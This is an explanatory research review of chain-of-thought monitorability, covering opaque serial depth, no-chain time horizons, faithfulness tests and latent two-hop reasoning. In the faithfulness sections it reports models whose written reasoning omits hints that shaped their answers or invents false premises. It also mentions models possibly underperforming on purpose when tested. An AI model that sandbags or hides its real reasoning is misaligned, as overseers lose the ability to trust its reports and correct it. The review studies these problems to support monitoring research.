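The calculation depends on a judgment about what people can read. For example, Google's text diffusion model DiffusionGemma starts with a block of random tokens and revises all of them together in up to 48 rounds. Between rounds, it passes on the current tokens and a vector for each position. If the vectors count as unreadable, the bound is 608,016, or 28.6 times that of the corresponding Gemma 4 model. If they count as readable, the bound is 23,571, or 1.1 times that of the Gemma 4 model.

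To find out which figure was fairer, Engels and colleagues limited each vector to information about the eight most probable tokens at its position. The model did as well as before on coding, maths and science tests. Many of the eight tokens had no clear meaning, but when the researchers kept only the more probable ones, most were guesses at the final text at the same position or nearby. This supports the lower figure for DiffusionGemma, although further training could make the vectors harder to interpret.

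Brown-Cohen and colleagues had suggested two ways to decide whether a point is readable. One is to test whether people can use it to answer questions about the model's reasoning. The other is to consider what training optimised it for. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, developed the training criterion into a rule that developers can apply before they train a model. At Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, they proposed that a point counts as readable if it meets three conditions:

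1. The model began by learning to produce material there that people understand, such as text, code or images.
2. It can output only tokens that got their meaning from that early training.
3. Nobody has since changed the model to treat those tokens as a different kind of data.

Coconut's vectors don't count as readable because they aren't tokens from the original vocabulary, and a chain of thought written in newly invented symbols is excluded for the same reason. DiffusionGemma's vectors don't count either, regardless of what researchers can extract from them. But an ordinary chain of thought still counts as readable even if later training turns it into gibberish. Sheffield and colleagues accept this because they want a measure that is available before training. A low figure for a finished model therefore doesn't guarantee that anyone can follow its chain of thought.

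They also changed the circuits. Any function of two 32-bit numbers now counts as one gate, and a fixed ceiling of 10²⁶ gates replaces the polynomial limit on circuit size. For a standard transformer with *L* layers, hidden states of length *d* and a text of *S* tokens, the new depth is roughly:

*L* × (4 log₂ *d* + log₂ *S* + 17)

with both logarithms rounded up. The smallest Gemma 3 has 26 layers, hidden states of length 1,152 and room for 32,768 tokens, which gives 26 × (44 + 15 + 17) = 1,976. A more careful count gives 1,954, less than half of the 4,490 that Brown-Cohen and colleagues found for the same network. The raw numbers therefore mean little unless the same convention produced them, and Sheffield and colleagues recommend that companies with secret designs report their depth as a multiple of a public model's.

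On this measure, no open model that writes a chain of thought has a depth above 17,000. Depth has grown roughly with the fourth root of the number of weights a model uses per token. Sheffield and colleagues expect depth to double every three to four years if training budgets keep growing as they have.

Depth limits how much serial computation a network can do, but a network can leave most of that capacity unused. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has an unusually high measured depth because each of its layers repeatedly rescales a set of 16 numbers. This rescaling accounts for about 12,200 steps and involves no learned weights, so Sheffield and colleagues regard the result as a flaw in the measure. The models that Detkov and colleagues tested were deep enough for two lookups but often failed to combine two facts they had learned.

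A depth calculation therefore reveals little about how a model answers the question about the mother of the singer of "Superstition". Any current model has enough depth to find Stevie Wonder and then Lula, and enough storage to have memorized the answer. The calculation is more useful for long problems, where it can show that a model that wrote no intermediate steps must have used a parallel method or a shortcut.

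### How long a task can models do without writing?

Researchers can also directly measure what models achieve without a chain of thought. Sheffield and colleagues recommend such tests as a complement to depth, and cite *Think Fast*, which Gould and colleagues published in June 2026. It estimates the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete with a 50% success rate without writing any steps. This length is the model's time horizon without a chain of thought. The tests include arithmetic, competition maths, chess puzzles, sudoku, crosswords and ARC grids. In most of them the model must answer with a single token, so it has only one forward pass once it has read the question.

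A curve relates human time to success. If *t* is the time a person needs and *h* is the model's horizon, then, after a correction for lucky guesses:

probability of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)ᵃ)

The probability of success is one half when *t* equals *h*, and the exponent *a* determines how quickly it falls as tasks get longer. GPT-5.5 had a horizon of 3.0 minutes, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 50 seconds to 62 minutes.

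In September 2026, researchers ran 37 of these tests on GPT-6 Astra. It scored at least 98 percent on ten of them, while GPT-5.5 did so on four. Accuracy rose from 39 to 77 percent on the competition maths problems and from 28 to 92 percent on the first version of ARC.

The scores were so high that the method stopped working well. Astra had nearly solved many of the tests, including some with long tasks, but still failed at short number puzzles, so the fitted curve was almost flat. With an exponent of 0.28 and a horizon of 2.5 hours, the formula predicts 35 percent success on tasks that take a person 25 hours, although nobody had tested Astra on such tasks. The flatness also means that a small change in the data moves the curve's halfway point a lot.

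The researchers tried several remedies, which gave very different estimates for the tests with single-token answers:

| Tests included | Estimated horizon |
|---|---|
| All 31 | 2.5 hours |
| Only those that Astra had not nearly solved | 9.2 minutes |
| All 31, plus ten imaginary tests with tasks of 2 to 96 hours, all scored as zero | 18.7 minutes |

The researchers' own best guess was 15 to 40 minutes. The imaginary tests are hard to defend because they assume that Astra fails at everything longer than two hours, and whether it does is part of what the researchers wanted to find out. Leaving out the tests Astra had nearly solved errs in the opposite direction, since it discards Astra's best results. A safer conclusion is that the horizon is probably above eight minutes and that no single number describes it well. Estimates for individual tests ranged from 15 seconds for KenKen, a number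 puzzle, to 2.6 hours for spotting sabotage in another AI system's actions.

Human time is also a poor guide to the number of serial steps. A person might spend ten minutes on a science question that a model answers from memory, or check one by one a hundred possibilities that a model can check in parallel. Astra's accuracy on competition maths problems rose by about 12 percentage points when the researchers added 500 counting tokens to each problem as filler. In a standard transformer, filler tokens add positions to compute in but no serial depth, so at least part of what limited Astra on these problems was something other than depth.

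Low scores are hard to interpret too. Sheffield and colleagues point out that a model may not use its full ability when it has to answer at once, or may underperform on purpose. Researchers can train it on similar problems to bring out that ability, but the training may teach it something new.

### Does looping explain Astra's jump?

Many people connected Astra's results with the unconfirmed report that the model is a looped transformer. Pachocki's statement that Astra's depth is within a factor of two of GPT-4's seems to make that explanation unlikely.

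Pachocki's baseline was GPT-4, however, and Sheffield and colleagues think the models OpenAI released just before Astra may have been as deep as GPT-4 or somewhat shallower. If so, Astra could be two or three times as deep as its immediate predecessors and Pachocki's statement would still be true. Sheffield and colleagues also find it plausible that extra depth partly explains why Astra's chain of thought is less informative to people monitoring it. Pachocki says the general decline in how well people can monitor chains of thought has causes that don't depend on architecture.

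A more direct test of serial ability gives a model starting values for four variables and a list of changes to them. For example, the variables might start as *a* = 8, *b* = 9, *c* = 2 and *d* = 3, and the changes might be *b* = *b* − *d*, *d* = *a* + 1, *b* = *b* − *c* and *c* = *d* − *b*. Applying these in order sets *b* to 6, *d* to 9, then *b* to 4 and *c* to 5. The model has to give one final value without writing any others. Astra could handle lists about four times as long as the next best OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, could handle, and seven times as long as GPT-4 could.

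Some of Astra's lead came from shortcuts. The original lists included multiplication and division, which make some results much more likely than others, so Astra could sometimes predict the final value without doing every step. New lists used only swaps, or only addition, subtraction and a bitwise operation, so that the final result could be any value. All the models did worse on these, but Astra still led by a factor of about three.

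If Pachocki's figure covers all the computation between written tokens, depth has at most doubled, and that alone can't explain a sevenfold lead over GPT-4. Better training could explain much of the lead, because GPT-4 may have used only a small part of its depth. Astra may also do more of the work in parallel.

The figure may also leave out some serial computation. In a standard transformer, as in a simple looped one, the early layers at a new token can't read what the late layers computed at previous tokens. *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* also describes a variant that relaxes this limit. Transformers are usually run with a cache of vectors from earlier positions, which attention reads, and in this variant different loops share the same space in the cache. Suppose a model loops ten times per token but has space for only five sets of vectors. The sixth loop overwrites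 what the first one stored, so the first loop at the next token reads the results of the sixth loop at the previous token. Each token can then add about five loops to the longest hidden path, or about 5,000 loops over 1,000 tokens, even if the tokens are meaningless filler.

Sheffield and colleagues agree that such a design would greatly increase opaque serial depth, in proportion to the number of tokens. There is no direct evidence that Astra uses it, but Pachocki didn't say in his statement how Astra's cache works, or whether the depth he gave was for one token or a whole response. Better training, ordinary looping and a shared cache could each produce the scores outsiders have measured. To distinguish these explanations, OpenAI would have to publish the design or compare Astra with a model trained the same way but without loops.

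## Testing whether the written chain of thought carries the computation

Writing a chain of thought gives a model far more serial depth than a single forward pass, but only if the later tokens depend on the earlier ones. Suppose someone asks a model for the capital of the country where Taq-i Kisra stands. It writes "Taq-i Kisra is in Iraq, and the capital of Iraq is Baghdad", then answers "Baghdad". The model may have needed the written word "Iraq" to find the answer, or it may have already computed "Baghdad" while reading the question. In the second case, the text only explains an answer the model reached another way, which researchers call post-hoc reasoning. Both cases produce the same transcript, so researchers have to change the text and check whether the answer changes.

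Post-hoc text can still be accurate. The network may have identified Iraq in its hidden states, used it to find Baghdad, and then written down the same two steps. Although the answer didn't depend on the text, the chain would be faithful because it reflects what the model relied on. Changing the text therefore tests directly whether the answer depends on it, but gives only indirect evidence about faithfulness.

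### Removing, cutting and rewriting the text

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) developed a set of tests that researchers still use. They gave a 175-billion-parameter model eight sets of multiple-choice questions, sampled 100 chains of thought for each question, and then asked for the answer. The chains averaged four sentences.

The simplest test is to remove the chain and see whether the answer changes. On AQuA, a set of algebra problems, the model got 28 percent right without a chain and 43 percent with one. On easy school science questions, it got 96 percent either way. If the answer changes, it depended on the text in some way, though perhaps only because the text gave the model extra positions to compute in. If the answer stays the same, the model didn't need the text but may still have used it when it was there.

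To find when a model's answer becomes fixed, Lanham and colleagues cut each chain of thought after every sentence and asked the model for an answer at each point. On three sets of science questions, the chain changed the model's answer less than 10 percent of the time. On AQuA it did so more than 60 percent of the time, and the answer often didn't settle until the last two sentences. If the answer stays the same after a cut, the missing sentences may have been redundant, or the model may have done the remaining computation in its layers. A changed answer suggests that the missing sentences mattered, but the model might also do badly because it rarely has to answer halfway through a chain.

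How much the model relied on its chain of thought had little to do with how much the chain improved its accuracy. On LogiQA, a set of logic questions from a Chinese civil service exam, writing a chain raised accuracy by only one percentage point. Yet the model's answers depended on the chain more there than on any other question set except AQuA, so a model can work through its text and still reach a wrong answer.

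A more direct test is to insert an error. One AQuA problem says that 30 percent of an imaginary people own a TV, and that 24 percent of those own at least four. The model multiplied the two figures and got 7.2 percent. Lanham and colleagues had another model change the 24 to 20 in the written chain, then let the first model continue. It calculated 6 percent, which wasn't one of the options, and chose 4.67 percent, although 7.2 was slightly closer. Lanham and colleagues counted any change of answer, so their figures include both answers that followed from the error and answers that the error merely disrupted.

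An unchanged answer is also ambiguous, because the model may have ignored the text or noticed the error and corrected it in a later step. Some of the inserted errors may not have been errors at all, since the researchers vouch for only about 80 percent of them. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) describes a newer design that corrupts one step and deletes everything after it, so the model can't correct itself in writing, though it could still do so in its hidden states. This design also needs a comparison with an uncorrupted chain cut at the same place, because the cut alone might change the answer.

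*Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (2023) reports that corrupting the written reasoning changed the answer much more often when the model had split the question into subquestions than when it had written an ordinary chain of thought.

Paraphrasing a chain of thought tests whether its wording encodes information that a reader would miss. Lanham and colleagues had another model reword the beginning of each chain without seeing the question, then had the original model continue from the reworded text. Accuracy hardly changed, which is evidence against such encoding. But the result would be the same if the answer didn't depend on the text at all, so a paraphrase test is informative only when another test has shown that it does.

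Finally, researchers can replace the chain with filler tokens such as dots. If the model does as well with dots as with words, it needs only the extra positions. Lanham and colleagues found that adding any number of dots brought no gain on any of the eight sets and a slight loss on some. In that model, the benefit of a chain seems to have come from its content.

Larger models relied on their text less. On seven of the eight sets, a 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer after writing a chain more often than the 175-billion-parameter model did. Larger models also relied less on the text when adding 2 to 16 numbers, and models of a given size relied on it less for easier sums. So a result for one model may not hold for a stronger one, even on the same questions.

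### Answers fixed before the text begins

If a model has already settled on an answer, researchers may be able to read it from the hidden states before the model writes a word. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, tried this on five models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. Each question had two possible answers, for example whether a sentence about sport was plausible. The prompt ended with "Let's think step by step:", and they recorded the hidden state at the colon. They averaged the hidden states from questions that the model went on to answer "yes", did the same for "no", and took the difference:

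*w* = *μ*(yes) − *μ*(no)

This method predicts "yes" more strongly the more closely the hidden state for a new question points in the direction of *w*. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the predictions scored above 0.98 for every model on questions about anachronisms and about acceptable social behaviour, but only 0.69 to 0.88 on logical deduction. Writing a chain also tended to help most on logical deduction, where it raised the accuracy of Gemma 2 9B from 65 to 90 percent, so that model seems to have computed many of these answers while writing.

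An early answer may also come from memory. *On Reasoning Correctness Directions* (2026) raises this problem for classifiers that detect a correct answer partway through a chain. The MATH problems were public before the models were trained, so the classifiers may partly be detecting memorized answers.

Cox and colleagues also replaced the chain with an ellipsis, which changed at most 20 percent of answers in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task. This fits with the models deciding on their answers early. Substituting a chain that argued for the wrong answer often had a larger effect. On anachronisms, where writing the chain helped least, it changed more than half of each model's answers. An error-insertion test can therefore make an answer look dependent on the text even if the model would have given the same answer without it.

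In a further experiment, they pushed the hidden states along *w* while the models were writing. This reversed answers more often than an equally large push in an unrelated direction. One model supported its new answer by inventing the premise that Lionel Messi is a basketball player. In other cases the premises stayed true but the conclusion didn't follow from them. However, the push continued while the model produced its final answer, so it may have changed the answer directly rather than through an earlier decision. The same method rarely changed the answers of the one model they tested that had learned to reason through reinforcement learning.

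### Hints that the text leaves out

Another way to test faithfulness is to plant a reason for a particular answer in the prompt and check whether the model mentions it. In an experiment described by Lanham and colleagues, Turpin and colleagues (2023) biased the worked examples in a prompt towards an answer. The model gave that answer, but its chain of thought offered other reasons and didn't mention the bias. Chen and colleagues (2025) later gave hints to models trained to reason and tested whether they mentioned them. *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) reports that the rate at which these models revealed hints they had relied on was often below 20 percent, but far higher in some settings.

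These experiments show that a chain can leave out something that affected the answer. In reply, *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) argues that the answer may still have depended on the text. A hint can change what the model writes, and the new text can then change the answer without mentioning the hint. One hint in the paper was a sentence saying that a Stanford professor thought the answer was, for example, A. Others put the answer in metadata or marked it with black squares. When a hint changed a small model's answer, at least 80 percent of the chains didn't mention the hint.

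They used causal mediation analysis to separate the two routes. Let *x* be the question and *c* the chain that the model writes for it. Let *x*ₕ be the question with the hint and *c*ₕ the chain that the model writes after seeing the hint. If *p* is the probability of the hinted answer, given a question and a chain, then:

direct effect = average of *p*(*x*ₕ, *c*) − *p*(*x*, *c*)

indirect effect = average of *p*(*x*, *c*ₕ) − *p*(*x*, *c*)

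Suppose *p* is 0.1 with the original question and chain, 0.2 when the researcher adds the hint but keeps the original chain, and 0.4 when the researcher uses the new chain without the hint. The direct effect is then 0.1 and the indirect effect is 0.3, so more of the hint's influence passes through the chain.

Zaman and Srivastava found a clear indirect effect of the professor hint for all three small models on all three sets of questions. The direct effect was generally larger for the metadata hint, while the indirect effect was generally larger for the black squares.

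Some of the influence therefore passed through text that never mentioned the hint, but the analysis doesn't identify which part of the text was responsible. Models sometimes state their answer within the chain, and a model that copied it would also produce an indirect effect. To rule this out, researchers could delete the stated answer and keep the steps before it.

Zaman and Srivastava also argue that some omissions occur because a chain is a compressed account. When they sampled 16 chains per question from Gemma 3 4B, at least one mentioned the professor about 90 percent of the time. Extra samples made little difference for the other two hints in the small models. The 90 percent figure is uncertain because a language model judged whether each chain mentioned the hint. Only 36 percent of the mentions it reported were real, and it missed more than two thirds of the real ones.

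### Computing over dots

Transformers can learn to use dots, although Lanham and colleagues' model gained nothing from them. In *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) trained a model with 34 million parameters to decide whether a list contains three entries whose digits sum to a multiple of ten in every position. The list 05, 75, 22, 13 contains three such entries, 75, 22 and 13, because 7 + 2 + 1 and 5 + 2 + 3 both equal 10. On lists of twelve three-digit entries, the model was right 100 percent of the time with dots before the answer. Models that had to answer immediately were right 66 percent of the time, which is close to guessing on this task.

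The dots let the model check many combinations at once. One layer can add a different pair of entries at each dot, and the next can look for a third entry that completes the sum. The answer position then checks whether any dot found a match.

The models learned this only when half their training examples contained written sums of pairs, which can all be computed in parallel. Training on dots alone did not help, and neither did training on written chains whose later steps depended on earlier ones.

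Larger models have since started to benefit from filler without this special training. In tests from late 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45 percent of a set of competition maths problems when it had to answer immediately, and 51 percent when the prompt also included the numbers from 1 to 300 or repeated the problem several times. Changing how the prompt described the filler made almost no difference, which suggests that the extra tokens themselves helped.

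Brauer and colleagues found the same effect in two open models. On small systems of equations, filler raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy from 31 to 61 percent and Kimi K2's from 18 to 36 percent. On questions such as "What is the age at which Mozart died plus 93?", DeepSeek V3 improved from 54 to 72 percent. Filler placed before the question didn't help. This makes sense if the model uses the filler positions to work on the question, because each position can't attend to text that comes after it.

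Brauer and colleagues then looked for the intermediate results by applying the model's output step to the hidden states at the filler positions. One task was to add two numbers the model had to recall, such as the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon. The first number tended to appear early in the filler and the second later, with the sum in the last layers just before the answer. When the model got the answer wrong, both numbers usually still appeared but the sum did not, meaning the model had retrieved the numbers but failed to add them.

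To test whether the answer depended on these hidden states, they took the stored vectors at the filler positions from one question and inserted them into another. For the one-fact additions, the two questions added the same number to different facts. With 100 dots, the first question's answer rose from about 96th to 11th in the model's ranking of possible next tokens, but the model gave that answer only 13 percent of the time. For the equations, it did so 6 percent of the time. The filler positions therefore carry information that affects the answer, but because the model usually didn't switch to the first question's answer, it must also rely on information stored elsewhere.

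### Why hard problems depend on the text

Dots add positions but no serial depth, so they help only with work that the network can do in parallel. *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (2025) proves a strong version of this limit for transformers whose attention selects one position at a time. These transformers can decide whether a string of 0s and 1s has an odd number of 1s by writing a chain of thought with a number of tokens proportional to the string's length. With dots alone, the number of tokens they need eventually exceeds any fixed power of that length.

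This is why the written text is more likely to carry the computation on hard problems. A current model has enough layers to compute the answer "Baghdad" before it writes anything, so its chain about Taq-i Kisra may only explain an answer it already has. By contrast, Li and colleagues' small transformers had to write down each arrangement to keep track of the cups. The results for logical deduction and longer sums fit this account.

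How difficult a problem is depends on the model. If one model has to write out its steps to solve a problem, its successor may be able to solve it within its layers, particularly if the successor is looped. Even when a model needs to write out its steps, those steps may be wrong.

### Invalid steps that still help

Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, studied this with school maths problems whose solutions a program can check step by step. They trained a model with 124 million parameters only on correct chains, for problems with up to 15 operations. The model's correct answers came with an invalid chain 0.5 percent of the time on problems with 15 operations and 31.6 percent of the time on problems with 23.

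In just over half of those invalid chains, the arithmetic was right but a step used the wrong quantity, so a reader could find the error only by going back to the problem. Such a step can still give the right number. In one problem, two different quantities both equal 21, so using one in place of the other doesn't change the result.

Puduppully and colleagues also trained models on corrupted chains. In some training sets they shuffled all the words and numbers in the first part of each chain, and in another they paired each problem with a chain from a different one. The table shows the percentage of correct answers. A model that always answered zero would score about 15 percent.

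| Chains in the training data | Up to 15 operations | Exactly 15 | 23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 100.0 | 98.8 | 58.0 |
| First 10% of sentences shuffled | 99.9 | 98.5 | 60.1 |
| First 30% of sentences shuffled | 98.6 | 74.9 | 27.8 |
| Taken from another problem | 81.7 | 19.9 | 17.4 |
| No chain | 87.6 | 24.7 | 17.7 |

The models trained on shuffled or swapped chains learned to write the same kind of text, so none of their chains passed the check. Puduppully and colleagues emphasise that the model trained on swapped chains still got 82 percent right, but the model that wrote no chain did slightly better, so the irrelevant text seems to have contributed nothing.

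The shuffled text was useful, however. At 15 operations, the model with 30 percent of its sentences shuffled scored 75 percent, three times the score of the model without a chain. A person couldn't follow the shuffled part, but it still contained the right names and numbers. The model may have been using intermediate results from text that no longer stated how they were related.

*Beyond Semantics* (Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues, 2025) found a different result in models trained to find paths through mazes on a 30-by-30 grid. Models trained on the paths alone solved 10.0 percent of new mazes. Models solved 79.9 percent when the training text also included, before each path, a correct record of the steps taken by A*, a standard search algorithm. Models trained with records from unrelated mazes solved 83.3 percent, although none of the search records they wrote were valid.

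A search of one maze can't contain the steps for solving another, so the benefit must have come from something else. The model may have computed the path in its hidden states while writing the irrelevant record, as Pfau and colleagues' model did while writing dots. Or training on the records may have taught it something general about mazes. The accuracy scores don't distinguish these explanations. Accuracy fell when a small share of the records came from other mazes, then recovered as that share approached 100 percent. *Position* (2025), which argues that researchers should stop treating such tokens as thoughts, suggests that a consistent pattern in the training text may matter more than the text's meaning.

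Rewarding correct answers didn't make the records more accurate. Valmeekam and colleagues used reinforcement learning to further train a model that had learned from correct records of cave-like mazes. Its accuracy on such mazes rose from 56 to 89 percent, but the share of its records that were valid fell from 81 to 43 percent. Published methods for training reasoning models also mostly reward the final answer, although Valmeekam and colleagues used small models trained on a single task.

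### What a definition based on written tokens would need

Zhou and Raschka's definition counts a chain of thought as reasoning even if the model ignores it or the chain records a search of the wrong maze. Brauer and colleagues had Kimi K2.5 write its own filler. When it counted to 25 before answering, its accuracy on the equations rose from 29 to 46 percent, even though the count had nothing to do with the problem.

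Nwadike and colleagues want researchers to evaluate chains for faithfulness (whether they reflect the model's process) and validity (whether their steps are correct). But a model can write a valid chain that it doesn't need, and the shuffled chains show that it can use results from an invalid one. To find out whether the text carried the computation, researchers have to test separately whether the model depended on that text.

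Researchers can test whether the chain carried the computation in the Taq-i Kisra example with two experiments. In the first, they change the country named in the chain, delete everything after it, and check whether the model answers with the new country's capital. In the second, they remove the chain and check whether the model still answers "Baghdad". If the answer changes as predicted in the first experiment and the model fails in the second, the text probably carried the computation. If the answer changes but the model also succeeds without the chain, it has two ways of reaching Baghdad. Editing the text can't show which one it used originally, so researchers would have to examine its hidden states.

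## Finding intermediate results inside the network

If a model answers "Baghdad" to the Taq-i Kisra question without writing anything first, there is no chain of thought to edit. A researcher who suspects that the model used "Iraq" has to look for it in the hidden states. Researchers usually read the country from a hidden state, replace it with another country, and check whether the answer becomes that country's capital.

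### Reading and replacing a hidden state

One way to read an intermediate result is to train a probe, a small classifier that predicts the result from a hidden state. Hiraoka and Inui's letter classifiers were probes. For the landmark question, a researcher could record hidden states for a thousand landmarks, train the probe on 800 and test it on the other 200. A powerful probe might learn to derive the country from the landmark's name, even if the network hasn't computed it, so the researcher should also train and test the same kind of probe on the input vectors. If that probe is equally accurate, the layers may have contributed nothing.

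Another method, the logit lens, needs no training. It takes the model's own output step, which normally applies only to the top layer, and applies it to the hidden state *h*ₗ at a lower layer *l*:

probabilities at layer *l* = softmax(*Wh*ₗ)

If "Iraq" is the most probable token at layer 15 and "Baghdad" at layer 25, the model seems to have found the country first. The lens can miss results that the network stores in a different format from its output. A related method, Patchscopes, copies the hidden state into a second prompt, in place of a word the model is asked to describe. The description shows what the state contained.

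Reading an intermediate result from the network shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it. A model might represent Stevie Wonder whenever it processes the title "Superstition", even if the question is how many letters the title has. A probe would detect that representation even though the answer doesn't depend on it. Khandelwal and Pavlick found clear signs of the intermediate result in several tasks even when the model's final answer was wrong.

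To test for use, researchers copy hidden states from one run of the model into another, which they call patching. They might garble the landmark's name so that the model fails, then copy in one hidden state from a normal run. If the model answers "Baghdad" again, that state was enough to restore the answer. They can also do the reverse and copy a state from the garbled run into the normal one. If *p* is the probability of the right answer, then:

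effect of the state = *p*(normal run) − *p*(normal run with the garbled state)

Both experiments show where information that matters is held, but not what that information is. The results would be the same whether a state held the landmark's name or its country.

Swapping in a state from the Mount Rainier question has the same weakness, because the name "Mount Rainier" also leads to Washington, D.C. A better source is a question that has the United States as its intermediate result but doesn't mention Mount Rainier, such as one about the country that Abraham Lincoln governed. If a state from that question makes the model answer "Washington, D.C.", the country is a much more likely explanation.

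### Dallas, Texas and Austin

The best-known experiment of this kind is in Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025). It examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model released in 2024, completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". The model answers "Austin", and the experiment tested whether it identifies Texas as an intermediate step.

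A hidden state mixes many concepts, which makes it hard to change just one. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) addressed this by training a replacement for part of the network. The replacement is made of units called features, each of which often responds to one recognisable concept. The version for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features. The team then traced how strongly each active feature affected the others and the output.

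On the Dallas prompt, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to favour "Austin". A shortcut also favoured "Austin" without going through the Texas features.

The replacement only approximates the model. In a smaller test model, the best replacement predicted the same next token as the original on half of a varied set of prompts. Lindsey and colleagues therefore treated the traced route as a hypothesis and tested it on Claude itself. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the "say a capital" features, it completed the sentence with something other than a capital.

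For the swap, they ran the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas" and found the features for California. When they then suppressed the Texas features on the Dallas prompt and activated the California ones, the model answered "Sacramento".

The causal definition requires this result. The prompt still named Dallas, but the answer changed to the one the two-step procedure predicts. This is strong evidence that the model can answer the question by way of Texas. It is less clear how much the Texas route contributed in an ordinary run, because the shortcut was also active and the researchers chose how strongly to activate the California features.

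The experiment also can't show how common such routes are. Lindsey and colleagues say that their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that they chose their published examples from the successes.

### Which facts can a model combine?

Larger sets of questions better show how often models combine facts without writing out the steps. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2024) tested 41 models on questions such as which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. The answer is the United States, where Johansson was also born, so a model could get it right without knowing the year.

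To exclude such shortcuts, they searched about 4.8 billion documents and dropped every question whose first entity and answer appeared in the same document. They also dropped questions that a model answered correctly when the prompt said only "the person". Finally, they counted a question only if the model knew both single facts.

The best models then answered more than 80 percent of questions correctly when the bridge entity was a country, but only about 6 percent when it was a year. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 8.4 percent overall, mostly because 6,975 of the 7,232 questions had a year as the bridge entity. Scores were about three times as high on a similar set without these precautions.

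The difference between countries and years also showed up in the hidden states. Using Patchscopes on a smaller model, Yang and colleagues could read the bridge entity more often when it was a country. They suspect that facts about countries appear together more often in the training data.

Most companies don't publish their training data, so a search of public documents can't rule out every shortcut. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, avoided this problem by training four models on invented facts in separate documents, such as that Russ is married to Hay and that Hay was born in a city called Showing. The models learned the individual facts, and most could answer where Russ's spouse was born if they wrote out the steps. Without writing out the steps, all four did no better than chance, although their training included two-hop questions and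 answers about 450 other couples.

One possible explanation was that the network had stored the facts in the wrong order. If it looks up Russ's spouse, Hay, in layer 20 but stores Hay's birthplace in layer 10, it does so too late to use the birthplace. Balesni and colleagues therefore trained the marriages into the lower layers and the birthplaces into higher ones. This didn't help, and neither did training the hidden states to represent the spouse.

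The models did better when they already knew one of the two facts. Balesni and colleagues taught Llama 3 8B that a fictional person, Nadia Hassan-Virtanen, has Scala as her favourite programming language. The model already knew that Martin Odersky created Scala. Across many questions like "Who created Nadia's favourite programming language?", it was right about 20 percent of the time. No document could have linked Nadia to Odersky, so the researchers regard this as definitive evidence that a model can combine two facts in its hidden states.

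In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers from scratch on invented entities. The training data contained every fact on its own, but only some of the facts also appeared in two-hop examples. The models learned to answer new two-hop questions if the second fact had appeared in such examples, and they made some progress even if the first fact hadn't. If the second fact had appeared only on its own, their accuracy stayed near chance.

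Zhang and colleagues attribute this to what the upper layers learn in training. When a model answers a question about a single fact, its lower layers find the answer and its upper layers only pass it to the output. In a two-hop question, the lower layers find the bridge entity, and the upper layers then have to look up another fact about it, which training on single facts doesn't train them to do.

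A looped transformer avoids the problem because the layers that look up facts run again. When Zhang and colleagues made the model run the same four layers twice, it could answer all the types of two-hop question they tested. A failure found in a standard transformer may therefore not occur in a looped one.

Training from scratch also let researchers control which people appeared in a model's two-hop texts, which combine two facts, such as the birthday of someone's friend. In *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026) invented 100,000 people, each with a birthday, a birthplace, a friend, an enemy and other details. The model read a biography of every person, but only some of them also appeared in two-hop texts.

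With the best mix of texts, the model correctly answered 76 percent of two-hop questions about people in the combined texts, even though its later training on questions did not include them. It correctly answered about 1 percent of two-hop questions about everyone else, although it could answer most questions about single facts about them. The model may have memorized some of the answers behind the 76 percent, because the combined texts stated two-hop facts about the people in them.

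Karmim and colleagues conclude that a model must see entities in combined texts before it can compose facts about them. The Nadia example may not contradict this, even though the model had learned only one fact about her, because the bridge entity, Scala, was familiar, and ordinary text about programming probably mentions its creator in many ways. Like Nadia, the excluded people in Karmim and colleagues' experiment were never bridge entities. Together with Zhang and colleagues' results, this suggests that what matters most is whether the model has learned to use the second fact as part of a longer question.

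### Going straight to the answer

A model may know both facts and answer a question correctly without computing the bridge entity that links them. Khandelwal and Pavlick found this when they asked for the birth year of a film's director, with the director as the bridge entity. They then looked for a property of the tasks that would predict whether the model computes the bridge entity.

Their idea was that some tasks amount to a single shift. Let *e*(*x*) be the input vector for a film and *u*(*y*) the vector that the model uses to output the year. If one fixed vector *t* works for most films, the model can skip the director:

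*u*(*y*) ≈ *e*(*x*) + *t*

Khandelwal and Pavlick estimated the shift *t* from 100 examples of each task and measured how closely it predicted the output vectors for the remaining examples. The trace of the intermediate result was weaker in tasks where the shift fitted better, and the fit accounted for about 65 percent of the variation in the trace's strength between tasks. This correlation comes from a small number of tasks and doesn't prove that the shift causes the model to skip a step.

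A single shift can apply to films that weren't used to estimate it, so a direct route also needn't be a list of separately memorized answers. But the shift may not be very precise, because vectors for different years are probably similar. It could fit well and still narrow the answer only to the right few decades.

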